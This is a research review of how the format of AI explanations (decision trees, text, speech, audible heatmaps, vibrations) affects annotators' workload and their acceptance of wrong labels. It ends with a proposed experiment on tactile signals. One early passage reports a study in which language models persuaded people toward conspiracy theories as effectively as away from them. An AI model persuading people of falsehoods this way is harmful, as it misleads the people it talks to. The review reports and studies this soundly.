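Written reasons could help annotators by adding facts they lack and by directing their attention to the part of an item that matters. They could also mislead annotators, because fluent text can persuade people even when it is wrong. All three effects appear in these experiments.

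Facts clearly helped people who had no other way to check a claim. Most of the useful facts came from the retrieved Wikipedia passages, since ChatGPT's explanations were far less accurate without them. People who read the passages did about as well as people who read the explanations, so the explanations mainly saved time. In González and colleagues' study, a sentence of evidence also helped listeners and readers.

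There is stronger evidence that directing raters' attention helps. Raw search results did not help Jain and colleagues' raters, but a few quotations chosen from those results seemed to. Saunders and colleagues gave raters critiques that showed where to look for a flaw, and the raters found more hidden flaws. In the GPT-5-mini study, suggestions were most useful when they reduced the work of checking, for instance by narrowing a long text to one specific hypothesis. In Bertaglia and colleagues' study, all eight annotators who saw reasons named the highlighted words as helpful, but only three named the reasoning. The researchers point out that much simpler methods could produce such highlights.

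The results from Si and colleagues suggest that a wrong reason can mislead people even when they have the sources at hand, so written reasons probably do more than supply facts and direct attention. Doctors reading chest X-rays also caught fewer errors with written explanations alone. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion more directly, though it measured beliefs and not labels. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. The models shifted average belief substantially in both directions, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

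Truth still made a difference, however. Arguments against the conspiracies produced more of the large changes in belief than arguments for them, and later corrections undid the effect of the false arguments. Some participants in Si and colleagues' study also caught ChatGPT's mistakes by reading closely. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. Noticing a contradiction like this accounted for about 41% of the cases in which people correctly rejected a wrong explanation. They could not have done this with a label alone, but the check works only while models make mistakes that a careful reader can see in the text.

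## Workload and preference when the same advice is laid out differently

Some of Si and colleagues' participants caught ChatGPT's mistakes by reading its reasons closely. The layout of an explanation may change how much effort this takes. In a study of diagnosis, doctors found some layouts more demanding than others but were about equally accurate with all of them. In a study of mazes, people accepted fewer of a model's mistakes when its explanation was easier to check. Most of this research concerns decisions or games, and none of it collected labels for training data.

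### Four layouts for a diagnosis

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung conditions that are easy to confuse, such as early cancer and tuberculosis. The doctors had up to 90 seconds to read a patient's file. They then saw a diagnosis from a simulated conversational AI, opened its explanation, and chose one of three possible diagnoses.

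The explanation was a decision tree with branching criteria, a flowchart of steps and causes, a table of findings, or ordinary text with the key evidence highlighted. Each doctor used all four layouts with a system that was usually right and with one that made more mistakes, judging five patients in each of the eight conditions. After each condition, they rated their workload on the NASA-TLX and their trust in the system.

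| Layout | Workload | Time per case, more reliable system | Time per case, less reliable system | Trust (1–5) | Right diagnoses | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.87 | 79 s | 107 s | 4.05 | 97.3% | 5 doctors |
| Table | 7.34 | 85 s | 91 s | 3.02 | 96.8% | 3 doctors |
| Highlighted text | 7.92 | 87 s | 96 s | 4.17 | 96.4% | 8 doctors |
| Flowchart | 8.35 | 99 s | 113 s | 3.53 | 95.5% | 2 doctors |

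The tree was significantly less demanding than every other layout. The paper does not give the range of its workload score, but the tree and the flowchart differed by about 1.2 times the typical spread between doctors, which is a large gap. Chu and colleagues suggest that the tree's branches made the reasoning easy to follow, while the flowchart had more boxes and paths to take in.

Doctors made 220 diagnoses with each layout, and the percentages imply that they got six wrong with the tree and ten wrong with the flowchart. With so few errors, accuracy had little room to differ, and the experiment can't show whether any layout helps people notice bad advice. The paper also doesn't report how often each system was wrong or how often doctors followed its wrong advice. The doctors may have done so well partly because they studied each file before seeing the AI's answer, which annotators checking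 a proposed label usually don't do.

The time differences would matter more to a labelling company. Averaged over both systems, doctors took 17.5 seconds longer per case with the flowchart than with the table, or nearly five hours over 1,000 cases. The tree was the fastest layout with the more reliable system, but doctors using it took 28 seconds longer when the system made more mistakes, compared with 6 seconds longer for the table. Chu and colleagues think the extra time may have gone into verifying the advice. Another possibility is that mistakes are harder to locate in a tree, because one wrong branch affects everything below it.

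Doctors took longer with the less reliable system but did not report a significantly higher workload. An annotator may likewise find a layout comfortable and still work slowly with it, so time and perceived effort need separate measures.

Doctors trusted highlighted text more than any other layout, although the researchers had expected them to trust it least. Those who preferred it said that it was familiar and kept the whole clinical context. Doctors also trusted the more reliable system far more than the other (4.66 compared with 2.72), but there was no sign that the advantage of highlighted text depended on the system's reliability. The trust scores need some caution because the reported standard deviation for the more reliable system is 1.10. With an average of 4.66 on a five-point scale, that is possible only if nearly every score was a 1 or a 5.

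### Explanations that made an egg cooker easier to tune

*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) also compares layouts against giving no explanation. It does so for Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings for a machine when nobody knows the formula that links the settings to the result. A program builds a statistical model from the settings it has tried and uses it to decide what to try next. Engineers often adjust its suggestions by hand.

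In the experiment, 213 people adjusted a simulated egg cooker to produce a soft-boiled egg. The program suggested values for six settings, such as the egg's starting temperature and the altitude, but some values were wrong. People had five attempts per egg and learned after each one whether it was undercooked, overcooked or perfect. They cooked three eggs without an explanation and then three with a bar chart, a set of rules or a short text.

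All three formats told people which settings to change and which to leave alone. The researchers describe the formats as giving the same information, but the rules and the text gave a range of values for each setting to change, while the bars showed how strongly a setting was likely to affect the result.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs | 29% | 54% |
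| Mental demand (0–100) | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| Effort (0–100) | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| Own performance (0–100, higher is better) | 37.4 | 54.4 |

Mental demand fell by 5 to 8 points with each format, and neither success nor workload differed significantly between formats. These results do not establish the claim in the paper's title that format doesn't matter. With 71 people per format, the difference in mental demand between two formats has a margin of error of about nine points, which is larger than the average six-point reduction from explanations. One format could therefore have reduced mental demand twice as much as another without the test detecting the difference.

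The overall NASA-TLX score did not change significantly, even though mental demand and effort both fell. The performance rating may be the reason. A high performance score means failure on the standard questionnaire, but here it meant success. If the researchers averaged the six ratings without reversing that one, its 17-point rise would have cancelled most of the falls in the others.

The drop in mental demand may not come entirely from the explanations. Everyone first cooked the eggs without explanations, so they had more practice by the time the explanations appeared. The researchers varied the eggs so that people could not reuse their earlier settings, but people could still get better at using the sliders and the feedback. People also needed fewer attempts with the explanations, and a task that ends sooner may feel easier.

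In the egg experiment, someone who misunderstood a bar found out at the next attempt. Annotators rarely get this kind of feedback, so someone who misreads a bar while labelling may repeat the mistake for hours. The explanations in the experiment were also always true, so it did not test how people would respond to a false one.

### Text that players overlooked

Text and speech place different demands on someone whose eyes are busy. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) compared them in Overcooked-AI, a fast cooking game in which a player and an AI agent make soup together in a cramped kitchen. The agent announced what it was about to do in messages such as "Now I'll" followed by a task. Fourteen people read the messages in a bar at the bottom of the screen, 10 heard them, and another 14 played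 without messages. Everyone played four 80-second rounds and rated their workload after each.

Players without messages scored an average of 125 points, listeners 116 and readers 113, but none of these differences was significant. Readers and listeners gave almost identical ratings for mental demand (3.12 and 3.15 on a seven-point scale). Listeners rated their effort lower than readers did (3.23 and 3.71), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

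With groups this small, a null result rules out only large effects. The published averages and spreads are consistent with a true difference in score anywhere from 17 points in favour of text to 23 points in favour of speech, and with speech raising or lowering mental demand by more than a full point. The researchers calculate that they could reliably detect a difference between text and speech only if it was at least 1.12 standard deviations. Chu and colleagues found a workload gap of about that size between their best layout, a clear tree, and their worst, a crowded flowchart, so the game experiment could have missed any smaller effect.

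The comparison is also weakened because several readers did not notice the messages until the later rounds, so they were effectively playing without explanations for part of the experiment. One noticed them only in the last round because they had been watching the middle of the screen. These readers' workload ratings can't show whether text is easy to process, since an unread message takes no effort. An experiment on labelling could check for this by asking people after some items what the explanation was, or by tracking their eyes.

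All the listeners noticed the messages, but they felt less of a bond with the agent. They rated the bond 3.23 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.26 for readers and 4.65 for players without messages. This was the only difference in players' opinions of the agent that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The agent chose its task again at every step of the game, so it often announced one thing and did another. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that speech made each announcement sound like a promise. They also acknowledge that the synthetic voice varied between browsers, and a poor voice alone might have put people off.

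In Gaiser and Utz's experiments, hearing information made it more believable. Players of the game, however, could see within seconds whether a message was true. Annotators rarely can, so they may be more like Gaiser and Utz's participants. The overlooked text is more relevant to labelling, especially for video, where an annotator has to keep watching one part of the screen.

### A formula for comparing voice and text

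Rajhans and Khawarey propose a way to compare voice and text without large user studies. Their simulation uses formulas that treat an explanation as a message from the model to a person and measure how much of it the person receives.

Let *A* be the model's actual reason and *U* what the person understands. The entropy *H*(*A*) measures how uncertain the person is about the reason before receiving the explanation, and *H*(*A*|*U*) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference between them is called mutual information. Retention is the mutual information divided by the original entropy:

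*R* = (*H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*U*)) / *H*(*A*).

Cognitive load is a weighted sum of the explanation's duration *D* and its complexity, which is the entropy *H*(*E*) of the message:

*L* = *αD* + *βH*(*E*).

Dividing retention by load gives what the researchers call comprehension efficiency.

Suppose a model chose a label because of one of four features, each equally likely. The original entropy is two bits, because two yes/no questions would identify the feature. A reader takes 4 seconds over the explanation and remembers the feature, so no uncertainty remains and retention is 1. A listener hears the same message in 10 seconds and afterwards can't decide between two of the features, so one bit of uncertainty remains and retention is 0.5. Suppose also that the message has a complexity of two bits, *α* is 0.1 and *β* is 0.5.

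| | Retention | Load | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.4 | 0.71 |
| Speech | 0.5 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0 | 0.25 |

Text scores much better than voice here, but only because of the assumed numbers. The two formats would tie at 0.71 if the listener also remembered the feature and a second of speech were less tiring than a second of reading (*α* = 0.04). Rajhans and Khawarey allow the weights to differ between voice and text, but nobody has measured those weights. The results from their 360 simulated explanations therefore follow from the values they chose.

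Even with measured weights, efficiency would not predict label accuracy, because retention is highest when a person knows exactly why the model chose its label, even if the reason is bad and the person believes it. The proposal measures trust separately, as the average gap between how much a person trusts an answer and how likely the answer is to be right. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer with a 70% chance of being right has a gap of 0.2. But the formulas don't link this gap to what the person understood, so they don't account for someone noticing that the reason is wrong.

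### People check when checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) give a different account of why explanations so often fail. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they argue that people weigh the effort of checking a model's answer against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task alone, many people will just accept the answer. They will check more often when the explanation makes checking easier, or when a right answer is worth more to them.

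As a simplified example, suppose a model is right 80% of the time and annotators earn 50 cents for each right answer. Annotators who always catch the model's errors earn an average of 10 cents more per item than those who accept every answer, so checking is worthwhile if the effort bothers them less than losing 10 cents would. If a right answer earns only one cent, the gain falls to a fifth of a cent. If the pay stays at 50 cents but the model is right 95% of the time, the gain falls to 2.5 cents. As models improve, explanations therefore have to become easier to check for annotators to keep checking them.

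Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with 731 people in five studies. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw its route highlighted on the maze, and others read the route in words ("left, up, right…"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

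In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers with the highlighted route than with the answer alone. The highlighted route made no difference in small mazes, as the account predicts, because people could easily solve those by themselves. It also made no clear difference in medium mazes, where the researchers had expected it to help.

The written route was no better than the answer alone in mazes of any size. In medium and large mazes, people who read the route accepted significantly more wrong answers than people who saw it highlighted. Both formats gave the same route, so this is an unusually clean test of pictures against words. The comparison is still imperfect because the researchers recruited the written-route group later and compared it with people from the first study.

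Making the mistake more obvious reduced over-reliance further. None of the 15 people who saw the route turn blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong answer. But this requires a system that can detect where its own explanation goes wrong, and a system that could do so reliably would not need to give the wrong answer. In large mazes, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when a right one earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

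The maze is a favourable case for explanations because a complete route proves that the exit is right, and a break proves that the route is wrong. Most explanations for labels give no such proof. A heatmap over a bird's chest shows which part of the image the model used, but a person checking the label still has to know which species has that chest pattern. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether their results extend to such incomplete explanations, or to tasks with no definite answer, such as judging whether a post is toxic.

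The effort of checking also can't explain every result. In Si and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's explanations took much less time to use than the Wikipedia passages, yet they misled people more. An explanation that is easy to use can make an answer easier to check, but it can also make people feel safer accepting it. Checking effort explains results best when the explanation makes a mistake obvious to anyone who looks, such as a route that passes through a wall.

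### Liking one format and doing better with another

Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much people valued each format. They offered people a choice between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. They adjusted the lower offer after each choice until the person had almost no preference between the two options. In medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits (roughly two cents) for the highlighted route than for the written one. The highlighted route was also the format that helped them catch mistakes.

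Questionnaires often give different results. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) asked 231 people to predict the behaviour of a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane road. People watched four short clips and chose what the car would do next from five options. They then repeated this with an explanation of the rules the car followed. The explanation presented the same rules as a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified text with indented lines, or a short computer program.

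People made significantly more correct predictions with the tree than with either text. But they rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree and much more useful than the program. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between formats.

The researchers also scored accuracy and confidence together. Each right answer added the person's confidence to the score, from 0.2 for "not confident" to 1 for "extremely confident", and each wrong answer subtracted it. Someone who went from a wrong answer at 0.4 to a right one at 0.8 gained 1.2 points. The tree and the program both improved this score more than the simplified text did. So although people found the program the hardest to use and rated the text as more useful, the program did more to make them confident in the right answers.

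These results varied with computer science experience. The simplified text did relatively better among people with less experience, and people with more were less inclined to prefer text to the program. Whether people described themselves as visual or verbal learners made no significant difference. That weakens the case for matching formats to cognitive style, which rested on a small group in Spitzer and colleagues' analysis of bird identification.

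An annotator can predict what a model will do without knowing that it needs correcting. For example, someone who knows that the car always overtakes on the left could predict a dangerous move without recognising the danger. The study is therefore better evidence about understanding than about label accuracy, but it shows that people can misjudge which format helps them understand.

People may prefer visual or written explanations even when they perform better with the other format. In a study by Szymanski and colleagues (2021), people without expertise preferred visual explanations to written ones but performed worse with them. In the driving study, people preferred words but did better with a diagram. Designers therefore can't correct for preference by assuming that people always overrate pictures or always overrate text.

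Chakraborty and colleagues found no difference between their formats, so they suggest that designers could follow users' preferences. That is reasonable when every explanation is true, as in their study, but riskier when the model makes mistakes. Doctors in Kayser and colleagues' study ranked written explanations well above heatmaps but caught fewer errors with the written ones.

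## Explanations through non-speech sound and touch

A system can explain a decision through tone of voice, other sounds or touch, as well as through words, pictures or charts. In the experiment closest to ordinary labelling, people recognised emotions in voices better when they could play other recordings for comparison and read how the voices differed. Researchers in haptics, the study of communication through touch, have measured how well people recognise vibrations, but literature searches have found no controlled experiment that gave annotators tactile explanations.

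### Labelling the emotion in a voice

In *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, Zhang and Lim (2022) asked crowdworkers to label the emotion in short recordings. Actors had spoken neutral sentences, such as "kids are talking by the door", in eight ways, including calm, happy, fearful and angry. The explanations came from a neural network that recognised the emotion in about 79% of test clips.

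The heatmap started from a spectrogram, which plots a recording's frequencies over time. Grad-CAM, the method behind the chest X-ray heatmaps, scored how strongly each part of the spectrogram supported each emotion. To explain why the network chose anger over happiness, a program multiplied each part's anger score by one minus its happiness score. A part that scores 0.9 for anger and 0.8 for happiness gets 0.18, while a part that scores 0.6 and 0.1 gets 0.54 because it supports anger much more than happiness. Participants saw the result as a purple bar under the transcript, darker at the moments that mattered more.

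The researchers also built a generator that changes the emotion in a spoken clip while keeping the voice and words the same. A classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 31% of these synthetic clips (guessing would give 12.5%), so participants instead heard real recordings of the same actor saying the same sentence with other emotions.

Some participants also saw a list of cues that rated the clip as higher than, lower than or similar to a comparison voice in shrillness, loudness, average pitch, pitch range, speed and pauses. An angry voice, for instance, is typically shriller, louder and slower than a happy one, with more pauses and a similar pitch.

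The analysis covered 161 people in five groups. After eight practice clips with the right answers, each person labelled 16 clips by dividing 100 points among the emotions. The table compares each group with the group that had no explanations. Because they ran many tests, Zhang and Lim counted only *p*-values below 0.005 as significant.

| Explanation | Points given to the right emotion | Rated helpfulness |
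|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | No significant gain | Higher, but not significantly (*p* = 0.04) |
| Comparison voices | Higher, but not significantly (*p* = 0.016) | Higher |
| Comparison voices and cues | Higher (*p* = 0.0007) | Higher |
| All three | No significant gain | Higher |

Confidence ratings did not differ significantly between groups, even though people with the voices and cues labelled better. Time did not differ significantly either, at 21.0 seconds per clip without explanations and 26.1 with all three.

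The heatmap confused some people. In separate think-aloud sessions with 14 people, one thought the bar showed how the tone rose and fell. Some also listened for a rising tone at the end of a sentence, a sign of surprise that the list of cues left out.

Zhang and Lim conclude that adding the heatmap cancelled the benefit of the voices and cues, perhaps by distracting people. But they report only comparisons with the group that had no explanations. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another do not show that the two groups differ.

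The benefit may also have had little to do with the model. The comparison voices were ordinary recordings, and participants could play them until one matched. One participant described narrowing down the emotions, listening to the recordings of those emotions, and giving the most points to the closest match. A folder of labelled recordings might have helped just as much. Annotators of real phone calls rarely have recordings of the same caller saying the same sentence in eight moods, so they would need good synthetic voices. Newer voice generators may be good enough, which would make the experiment worth repeating.

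A repeat would also need a model that makes mistakes. Zhang and Lim's experiment could not measure over-reliance because they chose only clips that the network had classified correctly and hid its answer from participants. They hid the answer because they had found in a pilot study that people might copy it instead of studying the explanation.

### Playing back the part that mattered

Das and Hitzler (2026) point out in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* that most explanations of sound classifiers mark regions of a waveform or spectrogram. Few people can read a spectrogram. An audible heatmap instead plays the important parts of the recording. The idea appeared in research on recordings of spoken digits, where a user study found the audible version easier to interpret than the visual one.

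Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, train a second network to choose what to play. It reads the classifier's internal signals and decides which points of the spectrogram to keep and which to mute. If *X* is the spectrogram, *M* the mask (1 for keep, 0 for mute) and *y* the classifier's answer, training minimises

*λ*₁ loss(*M* × *X*, *y*) − *λ*₂ loss((1 − *M*) × *X*, *y*) + penalty(*M*).

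The loss is small when the classifier confidently gives the answer *y*. A mask therefore scores well under the formula if the classifier still answers *y* from the kept sounds but not from the muted ones. The penalty discourages keeping too much. A program then turns the masked spectrogram back into sound.

In an invented example, a model labels a street recording of rain, traffic and a braking train as "siren". The mask explains the model's answer even when it is wrong, so the playback should contain the squeal of the brakes. An annotator who recognises brakes will reject the label. But the squeal might sound more like a siren without the other sounds, and the playback would then mislead the annotator too. Biessmann and Refiano's partly masked faces may have misled people in this way.

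Fifteen listeners tested the method on nine recordings. They knew which sound the classifier had named, and rated from 0 to 100 how well each playback matched that part of the recording, taking audio quality into account. On five mixtures of two sounds, the method averaged 64.0, compared with 50.8 for an earlier method, Listen to Interpret. A version tuned for better audio scored 67.2.

Listeners slightly preferred the tuned playbacks, but these were less faithful to the model. In a larger test on mixtures, the classifier gave its original answer to 81% of the untuned playbacks but only 74% of the tuned ones. On recordings with added background noise, the untuned figure was just 42%, so the playback often lacked something that the original answer depended on.

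These ratings measure whether a playback sounds right to someone who already knows the proposed label. Nobody labelled anything, so the test can't show whether audible heatmaps help people catch errors. Listening to the heatmaps would also take time, because each playback lasts as long as the original recording.

An audible heatmap, like a visual one, doesn't show which quality of the highlighted part mattered. Das and Hitzler try to describe that quality by matching units inside a classifier to tags such as "soft" and "melodic". A system could put these tags into a sentence beside the playback.

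Sonification turns data into sound. For example, a tone could rise in pitch as a model's confidence in its label for a photograph falls. The annotator could keep looking at the photograph but would first have to learn what the pitch means. A tone would be less suitable for labelling audio recordings because it could drown them out.

### Confidence, warnings and locations by touch

The simplest tactile message is a warning, such as two pulses whenever the model's confidence is below 60%. The strength of a vibration could also indicate how confident the model is. A device could convey the location of an important area through a grid of motors on the skin, each standing for one part of the image, or through movable pins that rise to form the area's outline. The device could also vibrate when the annotator's finger passes over that area on a screen.

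Wang, Liu and Feng, in *RelicTouch*, built a device of this last kind for exploring pictures on a tablet. Motors on the backs of the fingers vibrate with a strength between 15 and 255. If *L* is the brightness of a point from 0 to 1, its basic strength is

15 + 240(1 − *L*^1.5).

The program gives darker points stronger vibrations and adds extra strength where brightness changes sharply. Everywhere else, it limits the strength to 35, the weakest level that people could feel in an earlier test. For example, a patch with a uniform brightness of 0.25 has a basic strength of 225, but the finger feels only 35 inside the patch and a much stronger vibration at its border. If a designer gave the program a heatmap instead of a photograph, people could feel the border of the area that influenced the model.

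People who feel a picture through motors on their fingers might not recognise the shapes in it. In one trial, a person who couldn't see the screen found the oasis in a picture of a desert, but the experts who tried the device had trouble with exact shapes. One expert knew that a pattern was triangular but still felt mainly changes in strength. More motors did not make the signals clearer. Twenty people rated their experience at 5.5 out of 7 with one finger, 5.1 with two and 4.5 with three. Wang and colleagues did not measure how accurately people could identify a picture.

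### How few vibrations people can tell apart

In *Touched by ChatGPT*, Ren and Belpaeme (2025) tested whether people could recognise emotions from vibrations. They asked GPT-4o how ten emotions would feel as pressure on the skin, then had it write code to produce matching vibrations. Thirty-two people wore a sleeve with 25 motors in a six-centimetre square on the upper arm and matched each ten-second vibration to an emotion. They were right 30.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

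Accuracy varied widely around this average. People recognised anger 69% of the time and confusion 13%. "Attention", the closest of the ten to a warning, reached 31%. When the vibrations represented six kinds of touch, such as a tickle or a rub, people were right about 45% of the time (guessing would give 17%), even though they could replay them. They often mixed up pokes, pats and taps.

The amount of information that got through can be estimated in bits. Picking one of ten equally likely messages takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If people are right at a rate *q* and their errors fall evenly on the other nine messages, they receive

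log₂ 10 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/9) bits.

At *q* = 0.303, this is about 0.23 bits. A warning that people always recognise conveys one bit if it appears on half of the items. Two signals that people never confuse could therefore convey more information than ten that they usually confuse. The 0.23 bits is a minimum, because a signal conveys more when people confuse it only with similar ones.

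People were better at sensing intensity. On a ten-point scale, they rated the calming vibration 2.3 for arousal and the angry one 8.0. Two or three clearly different vibration strengths may therefore be a safer way to show a model's confidence than a set of distinct patterns.

Ren and Belpaeme say that their vibrations worked about as well as touches between strangers in earlier research, where people recognised 37.5% of emotions. But they tested only whether the vibrations did better than that, and judging by the same numbers, the vibrations did significantly worse. However, participants had to guess what each vibration meant, and annotators who had learned two signals and felt them hundreds of times would probably do much better.

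They would still need that training, because a vibration can be easy to feel without having an obvious meaning. In *Affective Touch*, Nischwitz, Fabritius and colleagues gave two visually impaired teenagers a plush bear that produced four very different vibrations, from a single short buzz to a series of one-second bursts. The boys could partly match the vibrations to the intended emotions but found it difficult.

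None of these devices conveyed a model's reasons, and nobody used them for labelling. Their results suggest how much information a tactile explanation could convey, but they are not evidence about label accuracy.

### Annotators who cannot see or hear an explanation

A blind person can't use a heatmap as an explanation. In *The Perceptual Gap*, Choudhury (2026) searched four leading accessibility and human-computer interaction venues for research on this problem. Of the 1,092 papers that mentioned both accessibility and AI, 147 also used a term such as "explainable", and only five of those were relevant. Choudhury found another five elsewhere.

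Apps that describe images for blind people tend to give a confidence percentage but no explanation. Words are more flexible than pictures because a device can speak them or display them in braille, but speech is slow and braille displays are specialised equipment. Blind people may also be unable to check a description fully. They can feel the shape of an object in their hands, but not its colour or the background.

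Disabled people have also had little part in labelling. Choudhury gives the example of VizWiz, an image collection that disabled people helped gather but people without disabilities labelled and captioned. The survey calls for new interfaces that would let disabled people work with training data and evaluate models themselves.

The gap is smaller for deaf people who use audio models, because many explanations of those models are already visual. Audible heatmaps would widen the gap unless the system also offered text or a picture.

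Blind annotators can already label recordings, and can label text with a screen reader, which reads it aloud. A sentence of evidence may suit them best, because in González and colleagues' experiment it worked about as well read aloud as shown on screen. Coloured highlights would need a substitute, such as a short vibration when the screen reader reaches a highlighted word.

### An experiment on touch

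A fair test would give every format the same simple message. Suppose annotators label 120 short videos and a model proposes a yes/no label for each. The system marks 90 proposals as "probably right" and 30 as "check this". The researchers choose the videos so that 9 of the 90 and 15 of the 30 are wrong, which gives the model an accuracy of 80%. Each annotator would work in one of six groups.

| Group | What annotators receive with each video |
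|---|---|
| No help | Nothing |
| Label only | The proposed label |
| Sight | The label and one dot ("probably right") or two ("check this") |
| Sound | The label and one tone or two |
| Touch | The label and one pulse or two |
| Meaningless touch | The label and one pulse every time |

Video suits this test because annotators watching it could miss a visual signal, as some players of the cooking game did. Everyone would practise until they recognised the signals reliably. The group that receives meaningless pulses would show whether a vibration helps only by keeping people alert.

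The main measure would be the share of wrong labels that people accept, counted separately for labels marked "check this" and labels marked "probably right". Touch might help people catch errors in the first group but make them more likely to accept the nine wrong labels in the second. Researchers should also record how many correct labels people reject, their time per video, their confidence in each answer and their NASA-TLX ratings. They should occasionally ask participants what the last signal meant.

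Each group would need about 53 people to give the study an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong labels that people accept. This assumes a correlation of 0.1 between judgements by the same person. Comparing several pairs of groups would require more people. Training a new model on each group's labels would then show whether any difference between the groups affects the resulting model.

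A second version could use sound recordings, with both blind and sighted annotators. Touch may have a clearer advantage with recordings, because annotators can feel a vibration while they listen without it masking any of the sound. Testing explanations that show locations in an image would need a separate experiment, in which a heatmap and a tactile display divided the image into the same coarse grid.
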